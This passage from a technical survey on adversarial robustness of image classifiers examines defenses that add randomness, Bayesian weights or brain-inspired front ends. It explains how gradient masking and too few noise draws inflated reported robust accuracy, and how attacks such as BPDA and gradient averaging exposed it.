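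The operator raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench from 71.07% to 72.08%, a new record. Most of AutoAttack's attacks use gradients, though, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the missing gradient signal.

BPDA suits this operator very well. The output never differs from the input by more than ασ, so the identity function is a close stand-in for it. RobustBench lists the results of both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA for three networks, two on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100:

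| Dataset and base network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the networks scored 1.0 to 2.1 points higher with the operator than without it. Under BPDA, all three scored lower with it. The losses of 0.6 and 0.4 points could be due to chance, but the 2.1-point loss on RaWideResNet-70-16 is more than three standard errors, even if the two results are cautiously treated as coming from separate sets of images. One possible reason is that the operator shifts features by up to ασ on every image, attacked or not, which could leave barely robust images with too little margin to withstand an attack.

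Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points on any of the three networks, so the first half of the argument for MeanSparse, that small deviations carry little information the classifier needs, holds up. RobustBench's automatic warning missed the problem with the second half. The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's result for k-WTA as potentially unreliable, but not its result for MeanSparse, where the error was only two or three points and the gradient was zero in only some features.

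## Random noise and Bayesian layers

A random layer draws fresh noise on every run, so an attacker who computes the network's gradient twice gets different results, unlike with a k-WTA or MeanSparse network. The random layer makes each gradient noisy and also changes the network's average prediction. An attacker can remove the noise in the gradient by averaging many gradients, but the change in the average prediction remains, and it can make the network more or less robust.

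### How many gradients the attacker needs

Suppose that one component of the gradient has a mean of 1 and, because of the noise, a standard deviation of 10. PGD uses only its sign. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 10/√n, so if the noise is normally distributed, the sign is right with probability

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{10}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 54% with one draw, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. If the loss is linear and every component behaves like this one, each wrong sign cancels a right one. A single step to the edge of the budget then achieves about 8%, 68% or 95% of the largest possible increase in the loss.

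More PGD steps can replace more draws, but only if the steps are small. With one draw per step and steps of a quarter of the budget, the pixel values in this example move back and forth, and the attack levels off at about 26% of the largest possible increase. With steps one-tenth that size, it levels off at about 86% after several hundred steps. An evaluator who adds steps without shrinking them may wrongly conclude that the noise isn't masking any vulnerability.

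Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, describe the same effect geometrically. If the class scores are linear, a perturbation δ can't change the prediction to a given wrong class as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\|g\|_2 \cos\alpha}$$

Here m is the margin over that class and g is the margin's gradient, both for the noise drawn at test time. The angle α lies between δ and the direction that lowers the margin fastest. At 90 degrees or more, δ never succeeds. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, a perturbation in exactly that direction needs a length of 0.5. If noise causes the attacker to miss that direction by 60 degrees, the required length doubles to 1.0.

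Däubener and Fischer conclude that a larger gradient variance and a shorter average gradient are both associated with greater robustness. The variance helps only when the attacker's number of draws is fixed, because each additional draw improves the attacker's estimate of the average gradient. A short average gradient means that the average prediction is less sensitive to the input, and the attacker can't change that by averaging over more draws.

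### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) treated attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy is generally random. This game-theoretic argument is a reason to consider random defenses, but it doesn't show that any particular one is good.

Their module picks activations at random and sets the rest to zero. In a layer with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, each draw picks activation j with probability

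$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

The module draws r activations with replacement and sets those it never picks to zero. It divides each of the others by the probability of being picked at least once, 1 − (1 − p_j)ʳ, where p_j is the probability of picking activation j in a single draw. For the activations (5, 3, 1, 1) and four draws, the probabilities of being picked at least once are about 94%, 76%, 34% and 34%. If the draws pick only the first and third activations, the layer outputs (5.33, 0, 2.91, 0).

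The division keeps the average of each activation at its original value, which let Dhillon and colleagues add the module to a trained network without retraining it. It also limits the module as a defense, because the average output is exactly the same as without the module in a linear network and stays close to it in a deep one. An attacker who averages over the module's randomness is therefore attacking something very similar to the original, undefended network. The original test used mostly one-step attacks, so the effect of the randomness could easily have been mistaken for robustness.

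Athalye and colleagues used a weakened copy of the module when their averaging attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. A designer of the defense and one of its attackers explain the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). The copy made each prediction from a single run instead of averaging over many runs, as the original does. To restore clean accuracy to about 83%, Carlini had also doubled the number of draws per layer, so the copy dropped far fewer neurons.

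The attack failed against the correct version, which averaged 100 runs. Fewer than half of the targeted attacks succeeded at ε = 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples built on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested gradient masking. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, keeping the random pruning in the forward pass but computing the gradient as if the module weren't there. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. A noise-free gradient is worth trying on any random layer added to a finished network, since it worked here after an average of noisy gradients had failed.

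### Learning how much noise to add

Noise usually ruins the accuracy of a network that was not trained with it. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test-time noise with a standard deviation of just 0.02 reduced one network to random guessing. Training with the noise restores clean accuracy and can also improve the average prediction.

Random self-ensemble is the simplest version. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, add normally distributed noise before every convolution, in training and in testing. At test time they average the class probabilities over n runs:

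$$p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{\epsilon_j}(x)$$

For small noise, they show that the training loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\, L(f_\epsilon) \approx L(f_0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_\epsilon^2 L(f_0)\big)$$

where f₀ is the network without noise. The second term penalizes curvature in the loss, so training favors a smoother function. This could make the network more robust even against an attacker who averages.

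Liu and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with an attack that accounted for the noise and balanced the size of the perturbation against its success. At one setting, accuracy was 86.1% with the noise and 8.9% without any defense. At a stronger setting, it was 34.8% with the noise and 2.2% without. The attack doesn't cap the perturbation size, so these results aren't comparable with the PGD figures in other papers. A later comparison reports 40% accuracy under PGD for random self-ensemble and 46.1% for ordinary adversarial training, though on different networks.

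That comparison comes from Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, who let the network learn how much noise to add. Each value v in a layer, by default a weight, becomes

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's values and α is a learned number, one per layer. Under ordinary training, α shrinks almost to zero, because noise makes classification harder. Under adversarial training, it stays large in the first few layers. These are the results for a small residual network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

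| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Parametric noise injection | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| The same network with the noise off at test time | 85.48% | 31.45% |

In the bottom row, without noise, PGD gets exact gradients and the network is less robust than one that never had the module, which is a bad sign. Rakin and colleagues argued that the gain was real because the module passed the checks for obfuscated gradients from Athalye and colleagues and stayed ahead even against 100 PGD steps. But none of those checks involves averaging gradients, and taking more steps of the same size is a poor substitute for averaging.

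Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran the missing test. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the module, and attacked both with ten-step PGD and five restarts:

| Budget | No noise | With noise, one draw per step | With noise, 25 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
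| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At the larger budget, a gain of almost ten points became a loss of more than six. Popovic and colleagues tried five versions of the module, and with 25 draws all of them did worse than the plain network at both budgets. On a small vision transformer, three versions also fell below their baseline with only five draws.

Most of the noisy networks had higher clean accuracy than their baselines, by up to 4.4 points. Both results would make sense if the noise weakened the attack used in training. Pang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they stopped the training attack early.

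Learn2Perturb tries to stop the noise from fading during training. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, add noise θ · N(0, 1) to the output of each convolution, with a separate learned θ for every element. The training loss includes the term

$$-\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}$$

which rewards larger noise. The constant γ sets its weight, and τ grows during training so that the reward fades. Training alternates between updating the weights with the noise fixed and updating the noise with the weights fixed.

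With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Learn2Perturb has 85.3% clean accuracy and 56.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.2% and 49.4% for parametric noise injection. However, the larger noise that Learn2Perturb encourages can also make the gradient noisier. Jeddi and colleagues write that noise "makes the adversarial attack optimization harder", but an attacker can remove this part of the benefit by averaging gradients over many noise draws. The 56.1% would be much more convincing alongside results for a noise-free baseline and for an attack with increasing numbers of draws.

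### Aligning noise with the class weights

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add noise in only one place, just before the final linear layer:

$$h(x) = W(f(x) + z) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

Training learns the covariance Σ along with the weights and rewards noise that points in the same directions as the class weight vectors. A theorem for two classes motivates this. If an attacker can shift the noise-free score by at most Δ, the attack raises the chance of a wrong prediction by at most

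$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

The square root of wᵀΣw is the standard deviation of the noise in the score. If this standard deviation is 2 and Δ is 0.5, an attack can raise the error rate by at most 10 percentage points.

This bound holds against any attacker, but it limits only the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. Very large noise would close the gap by making both poor, unless training also pushes the scores further apart. The bound also applies only to predictions from a single draw of the noise. The noise enters the scores linearly, so averaging the scores over many runs recovers the noise-free network.

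The CIFAR-10 results look spectacular. A ResNet-18 without any adversarial training has 93.2% clean accuracy and 71.4% under PGD at ε = 8/255. Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged 50 draws per step, after finding that accuracy stopped falling at about 40. That is good practice, and the blur probably explains little of the result. But a comparison with the black-box Square Attack raises other doubts:

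| Budget | PGD with 100 restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.2% | 51.7% |
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 50.4% |
| 8/255 | 71.2% | 49.0% |
| 16/255 | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Square Attack lowers accuracy about 20 points more than the white-box attack does, and accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows sixteenfold. Both are standard warning signs. Eustratiadis and colleagues ruled out the first, but they did so by comparing PGD with an attack that changes only a few pixels and is much weaker than Square Attack.

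PGD may have failed for reasons unrelated to randomness. In the main tests it took ten steps of ε/10, too few to cross the box of allowed perturbations. Training also pushes the scores apart to compensate for the noise, which could flatten the cross-entropy loss. Alternatively, Square Attack may have benefited from its many queries, each of which draws new noise and brings another chance of a misclassification. Its results barely depend on the budget, which fits this explanation. An attack with a logit-margin loss and larger steps would help distinguish between the two explanations.

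### Random filters and diverging gradients

Other designs randomize larger parts of the network. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes a network that switches randomly among parallel blocks with different weights. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) shapes the noise in a hidden layer to match how activations differ between clean and altered images, and reports that this works better than unstructured noise. Structured and unstructured noise may obscure the gradient by different amounts, so a fair comparison needs enough random draws for both.

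Some recent modules are designed to make gradients differ between random draws. *DRIFT* (2025) does this by training a set of filters, chosen at random, in front of a frozen classifier. In its tests, raising the number of draws per attack step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy still fell by 6.3 points between 10 and 20 draws, so the true robust accuracy is lower than the reported one by an unknown amount.

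*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) starts from an adversarially trained network, freezes its weights, and inserts small trainable functions before its activations. Only these functions are then trained, on images with added noise. At test time, each noisy image is smoothed with 50 passes of a bilateral filter. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy under the paper's version of AutoAttack rose from 47.0% to 76.1%. This exceeds the RobustBench leader's 73.7%, although the network has only 6.2 million parameters and was trained without extra images.

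Ye and colleagues also measured how well gradients from different noise draws agree. The cosine of the angle between two gradients averaged 0.43 when they only added noise to the original network, but 0.00095 for the trained module without the filter. In other words, two gradients of the same image had almost nothing in common. If c is this average cosine and the gradients have similar lengths, the average of K gradients has a cosine of roughly

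$$\sqrt{\frac{Kc}{Kc + 1 - c}}$$

with the true average gradient. With 20 draws, this is 0.97 for the network with noise alone and only 0.14 for the module. By this estimate, matching 0.97 would take about 16,000 draws per step. That is a lot of computation, but not impossible. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations per step against k-WTA.

Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, and it was still falling. With the filter, accuracy leveled off at about 80% after 10 draws. The filter may make the network more robust, or 30 draws may still be far too few to show any difference.

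Several other results suggest that the attacks are failing:

- When Ye and colleagues trained the whole network together with the noise and the new functions, the gradients stayed aligned, with an average cosine of 0.51. Accuracy was 46.0%, no better than without the module, so the large gain appeared only where the gradients disagreed.
- Turning the noise off at test time, without the filter, lowered accuracy to 37.4%. The training had left the underlying network less robust than before.
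- An ℓ2 attack lowered accuracy from 82.3% to just 82.2%, while the original network dropped from 82.2% to 58.2% under the same budget.

Some evidence also favors the module. Square Attack, with 20 draws per query, left accuracy at 75.7%. An attack that switched off the noise while building its examples left it at 75.8%, although it ran for only 20 steps. An easy next test would be to take the gradient from the original network, as the attack that defeated stochastic activation pruning did. Ye and colleagues kept that network frozen inside the module, so any attacker with the weights has the original network too.

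Weight-covariance alignment and the filtered version of DIGN are thus the only modules here whose accuracy clearly stopped falling as their designers added draws, and both show other signs that the attack was failing. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws for testing random defenses, but no fixed number is safe when a module can be trained to make gradients point in different directions from draw to draw. A better rule is to keep doubling the draws until accuracy stops falling, and to measure the cosine between gradients to check whether the tested range was anywhere near large enough.

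### Distributions over weights

In a Bayesian neural network, training finds a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, typically a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation. Each run draws a new set of weights, and the prediction is an average over several runs. Averaging is meant to make the model harder to fool, because networks that give similar predictions on the training data may respond differently to adversarial perturbations.

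Adv-BNN, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines this with adversarial training. Its goal is roughly

$$\min_q \; \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[L(w, x+\delta, y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where q is the learned distribution over the weights w and p is a simple starting distribution, the prior. The first term is the usual adversarial loss, averaged over draws of the weights. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p and keeps the distribution from collapsing to a single set of weights. In the comparison by Eustratiadis and colleagues, Adv-BNN has 82.2% clean accuracy and 53.6% under PGD with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

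The same year, Zimmermann published a short re-evaluation, pointing out that the attack has to account for the random weights. After averaging gradients over draws of the weights, he found no strong evidence that Adv-BNN was more robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network. Popovic and colleagues later found the same for parametric noise injection, which also randomizes weights during adversarial training.

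Carbone and colleagues (2020) made a more ambitious theoretical case, proving that for very wide Bayesian networks with unlimited training data, the average gradient of the loss vanishes even if every network drawn from the distribution is vulnerable. For example, one sampled network's score might rise by 2 for each unit of some pixel value, while another's falls by 2. An attacker could exploit either network alone, but their average doesn't depend on that pixel. Unlike the blur, this would be a real gain, because averaging more draws only brings the attacker's gradient estimate closer to zero.

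The theory is hard to extend from the limit to a real network. The proof needs the exact Bayesian distribution, while practical methods approximate it, often with very similar networks whose gradients don't cancel. A zero gradient at the original image also doesn't rule out adversarial examples elsewhere within the budget, and gradient attacks that start from that image are badly suited to finding them. Carbone and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on small problems, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

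*Attacking Bayes* (Feng et al., 2024) tested the claim on Bayesian networks trained with the best available approximations and on others trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes much closer to the exact distribution. Even fairly simple attacks fooled all of them, as well as detectors that reject inputs when the network is uncertain. The paper traced earlier claims of built-in robustness partly to conceptual and experimental errors. The theorem may still hold in its limit, but it doesn't seem to describe any network that people can train today.

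More recent work no longer assumes that Bayesian averaging is enough to defend a network. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked images and tests them against the attack from Feng and colleagues, among others. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) develops attacks that estimate gradients by sampling and can target the model's uncertainty estimates as well as its predictions.

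### A trade-off between accuracy and protection

Gao and colleagues (2022) found two general problems with defenses that randomly transform the input. Most had too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD with enough steps, so attackers didn't always need averaging. The defenses also faced a trade-off, because a random transformation protects a network only if it changes what the network computes, but it must also leave predictions on clean images unchanged. Designers usually preserve those predictions by training the network to ignore the transformation, and the better this works, the less the transformation disturbs an attack.

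The same reasoning probably applies to noise inside a network. Ye and colleagues present their module as an exception because its predictions stay consistent while its gradients diverge. But if the predictions hardly depend on the noise, a perturbation that fools the network under one draw of the noise should tend to fool it under others. The module would then protect the network mostly by making that perturbation hard to find.

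The attacker still can't know which noise the model will draw next. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that EOT is really a transfer attack, since the model draws new noise after the attacker has finished. In its experiments on models that clean images with a random diffusion process, perturbations built under different fixed draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. A defender may fairly count this uncertainty as protection against an attacker who gets one attempt, but the protection disappears quickly if the attacker can try again.

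Lucas and colleagues (2023) point out that random models are vulnerable to persistent attackers. If a random model misclassifies an adversarial image 5% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success is 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty. A deterministic model that classifies the image correctly will do so every time. Lucas and colleagues also found that making a truly robust defense deterministic doesn't weaken it and makes it easier to test, so they advise designers to avoid randomness where possible.

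Randomized smoothing, which a later section covers, is the main exception. It uses noise to prove a bound on how much the average prediction can change, and the proof doesn't depend on hiding gradients.

### How to score a random model

A deterministic network is either right or wrong about an attacked image. A random one may be right 70% of the time, and papers turn this into a score in different ways. The table shows how much two attacked images would contribute to robust accuracy under four rules, if the draws are independent:

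| Scoring rule | Right in 70% of draws | Right in 40% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over very many draws | 100% | 0% |
| One draw | 70% | 40% |
| Right in all of ten draws | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| Right in at least one of ten draws | almost 100% | 99.4% |

(In the right column, the majority vote is wrong if the other 60% of draws agree on one class.)

Evaluating the average prediction is fair if the deployed model also averages, as random self-ensemble and the original stochastic activation pruning do. Averaging also makes an attack less likely to succeed by chance, but it doesn't always raise accuracy under attack. Liu and colleagues found that averaging 50 random draws gave about 8 points higher accuracy than using one under weak attacks, but lower accuracy under strong attacks, where most draws were wrong and only an occasional one was right. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that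 averaging ten draws lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.6 points.

A single random draw is appropriate when the model makes only one prediction and the attacker can't retry. Even then, the evaluator should average the result over many fresh draws for each finished adversarial example, because using one draw per image adds noise to the reported accuracy. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 draws.

If the attacker can resubmit an image, the evaluator should run the model on that image as many times as the attacker could and score the worst result. This rule also penalizes a model that sometimes misclassifies clean images, so the evaluator needs to score clean accuracy in the same way to avoid mistaking ordinary errors for successful attacks.

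The last rule in the table is useful only for showing that a defense is broken. Athalye and colleagues used it to score random resizing, which made their result of 0% accuracy very convincing. A designer who used it to claim robustness would count images as correctly classified even when the model gets them wrong most of the time.

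## Front ends modeled on biological vision

Brains are also noisy. A neuron in a monkey's visual system responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, yet the monkey still recognizes the object. Several groups have copied this noise and other features of early vision into a network's first layers, called the front end, hoping to gain some of the robustness of biological vision.

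### The argument from biology

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* points out that common corruptions such as blur or static hardly affect human recognition, and that people can't see the perturbations that break networks. Natural vision might therefore have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for features that stay the same as long as the object does. A network with the same bias might be robust without training on adversarial examples.

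*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that the networks that best matched recordings from macaque V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, were also more robust to attack. Dapello, Marques and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a network's features more like those in V1, which motivated them to build a simulated V1.

Resemblance to the brain doesn't limit how far an attacker can move a network's output. Researchers measure resemblance on a fixed set of pictures, but robustness depends on the worst perturbation of each picture, so two systems can respond alike to thousands of photographs and still respond very differently to an adversarial perturbation.

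V1 is also an unlikely source of stability. It responds to simple features like edges and bars, which makes it very sensitive to slight changes in an image, according to *Monkey upload*, a paper on aligning networks with monkey brains. People's robustness may arise later in the brain, or people may be less robust than they seem, since the perturbations they ignore were designed to fool networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead designed perturbations to target monkeys' visual neurons, and found these neurons about as susceptible as the units of adversarially trained networks.

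### Saturated neurons

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) was an early attempt to copy a property of single neurons. Many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in a weighted sum, which is why the linear classifier in the first section was so easy to fool. According to Nayebi and Ganguli, only about 10 to 100 inputs to a real neuron can add up linearly. Beyond that, active processes in the neuron's branches make it behave more like a switch. They reasoned that a small perturbation would rarely flip such a switch.

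To get similar behavior in an artificial network, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here h is the input to neuron i in layer l, and φ_c measures how far that neuron is from saturation, the flat part of its activation function. For ReLU, which is flat below zero, φ_c(h) is max(0, h). For the sigmoid σ, an S-shaped function that flattens out near 0 and 1, φ_c(h) is the slope σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). The weight λ grows during training, so the network first learns the task and then moves into saturation.

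They tested this on handwritten digits with a one-step attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25:

| Training | Sigmoid network, clean | Sigmoid network, attacked | Convolutional network, clean | Convolutional network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0% | 99.35% | 5.62% |
| Adversarial | 92.27% | 81.71% | 99.32% | 83.83% |
| Saturating penalty | 97.01% | 94.43% | 99.33% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks were more robust than adversarially trained ones and lost almost no accuracy on clean inputs. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported robustness to iterative attacks, but those attacks need usable gradients too.

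The next month, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) showed why the attack might have failed. Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated sigmoid network and found that over 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, small enough to be rounding errors. For 97.9% of the images, the whole gradient was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged.

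Rounding in computer arithmetic explains this. At an input of 20, the sigmoid's true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in single precision σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope σ(1 − σ) is 0. Halving the input to 10 changes the output only from 1 to 0.99995, but the slope becomes 0.000045, which the computer can calculate. Brendel and Bethge similarly computed the gradient with less steep sigmoids and tested the resulting images on the original saturated network, where accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In a ReLU network, the final probabilities had saturated instead, and scaling down the last layer to compute the gradient let the attack cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

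Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. But their copies reproduced the unusual weight distribution, with many values near zero and a few extreme ones, which Nayebi and Ganguli had likened to that of synaptic strengths in the brain. A network can evidently share that feature with the brain and still have almost no robustness. Saturation can also make a network look robust in evaluations that don't run an attack. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that saturation can inflate CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at random points near an image.

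### A simulated visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues built the VOneBlock, which simulates a whole stage of vision, the primary visual cortex (V1). It replaces the first layers of an ordinary network, and the combined network is called a VOneNet. An image passes through three steps in the VOneBlock before it reaches the trainable part of the network.

The first is a convolution with Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out toward the edges:

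$$g(u, v) = \exp\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2} - \frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f u + \varphi)$$

The coordinates u and v run across and along the stripes, f sets how fine the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways, and the two σ values set the size of the patch. The designers drew these parameters from distributions that neuroscientists measured in monkeys and fixed them, so training never changes the filters.

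The second step imitates two types of V1 neuron. A simple cell outputs the filter's response if it is positive and zero otherwise. A complex cell detects stripes regardless of their exact position. It combines the responses q₁ and q₂ of two filters, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, into a value proportional to √(q₁² + q₂²). If a striped pattern moves sideways by a quarter of a cycle, the responses might change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the output stays the same.

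The third step adds noise. In awake monkeys, the variance of a neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean, so a neuron that averages 4 spikes has a standard deviation of about 2. The VOneBlock rescales its activations to match real spike counts over 25 milliseconds, then adds normally distributed noise that follows the same rule. It adds this noise during both training and testing.

The designers attacked a VOneNet built on ResNet-50 with untargeted PGD on ImageNet, under three norms and at two small budgets for each. The ℓ∞ budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255. They also measured accuracy on ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and static. The attack column is an average over all norms and budgets:

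| Network | Clean accuracy | Under white-box attack | Under corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 with VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The comparison with adversarial training isn't fair, although a gain of almost 35 points under attack for a loss of 4 on clean images looks like a much better trade-off. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist a budget of 4/255, at least four times the ℓ∞ budgets in the test, so it had lost clean accuracy for protection that the test didn't measure. A network trained against 1/255 would probably have kept more of its clean accuracy and been a better baseline.

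### What the noise contributes

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the VOneBlock at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, with a small three-layer convolutional network behind it. They also tried replacing the simulated V1 with a scattering transform. This fixed set of wavelet filters involves no neuroscience, and small shifts of the image barely affect its output. The uniform noise in these results has a standard deviation of 0.2:

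| Network | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock, brain-like noise | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| VOneBlock, uniform noise | 63.75% | 0.00% | 5.64% |
| VOneBlock, no noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Scattering transform, uniform noise | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Scattering transform, no noise | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

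AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on every network with noise and stronger on every network without it, so the noise probably disrupted AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack alone, the VOneBlock would have ranked slightly above adversarial training. Robust accuracy is at most 9.5% for the VOneBlock and at most 26.2% for adversarial training, taking the lower of the two attack results for each network. Their clean accuracy is nearly the same.

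Almost all of the VOneBlock's remaining robustness depends on the noise. Without it, the filters and cells together score under 1%. The type of noise also matters, since uniform noise didn't help the VOneBlock but helped the scattering transform a lot. The scattering transform beat the simulated monkey cortex, as stated in the paper's title, but it did no better than adversarial training and its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. Averaging over more noise draws might lower the scores of the noisy networks further.

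In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied how the noise helps. They perturbed the same image in many ways and followed the resulting cloud of activations through each network. In an adversarially trained network, the cloud stays about the same size from layer to layer. In a VOneNet it grows, as it does in an undefended network, so the VOneNet isn't suppressing the perturbation. Its robustness comes from the noise, which spreads out the responses to the clean image until they overlap with the responses to the attacked one, making the two harder for later layers to distinguish.

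This explanation may account for why the gains shrink so much at larger budgets. Suppose the noise in one response has a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation of 1/255 shifts the average response by 0.5. Guesses from a single response about whether the image was clean or attacked would be wrong at least 40% of the time. At 8/255 the shift would be about 4, and the best guess would be wrong only 2% of the time. More noise would make clean and attacked images hard to tell apart again, but it would also blur the differences between classes. Dapello and colleagues found this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

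Some of the benefit may not depend on noise at test time. In a speech recognition network built along similar lines, adding noise only during training improved robustness, and keeping the noise during testing improved it further. The gain from training noise alone can't come from noisy gradients, because the network was tested without noise. There seems to be no published comparison of adversarially trained networks with and without a VOneBlock, so it's unclear whether the block would add any robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

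### Corruption and attack

Many later studies of such front ends measure robustness only to natural corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), for example, uses Tiny ImageNet-C, a set of small photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Good results on corruptions are weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because an attacker looks for the perturbation that hurts a particular network most, while fog or static isn't aimed at any network.

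Improving one kind of robustness can even reduce the other. In the ImageNet comparison above, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 36 points but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 6.5 points. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) notes that removing the finest Gabor filters from the VOneBlock makes the network more robust to blur but less robust to white-box attacks.

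Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added the stages that come before V1. Their RetinaBlock subtracts the average brightness around each pixel and divides by it, as the eye does when it adapts to light. It then applies filters that compare the center of a small area with its surroundings. One of its two pathways also divides the result by the local contrast. On Tiny ImageNet-C, the block raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by about 12% relative to the plain network, and adding a VOneBlock behind it increased the gain to about 18%. Clean accuracy fell slightly. The results are averages over four training runs, and the tests didn't include adversarial attacks.

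The RetinaBlock divides by the local brightness, which makes the features nearly independent of the lighting. This is ideal for a photograph that is too dark, but the block may not help against attacks. If the average brightness around a pixel is 200 out of 255, a change of 8 becomes 0.04 after the division, and where the average is 10, the same change becomes 0.8. Unless something limits the division, an ℓ∞ attacker has twenty times as much effect in the dark region.

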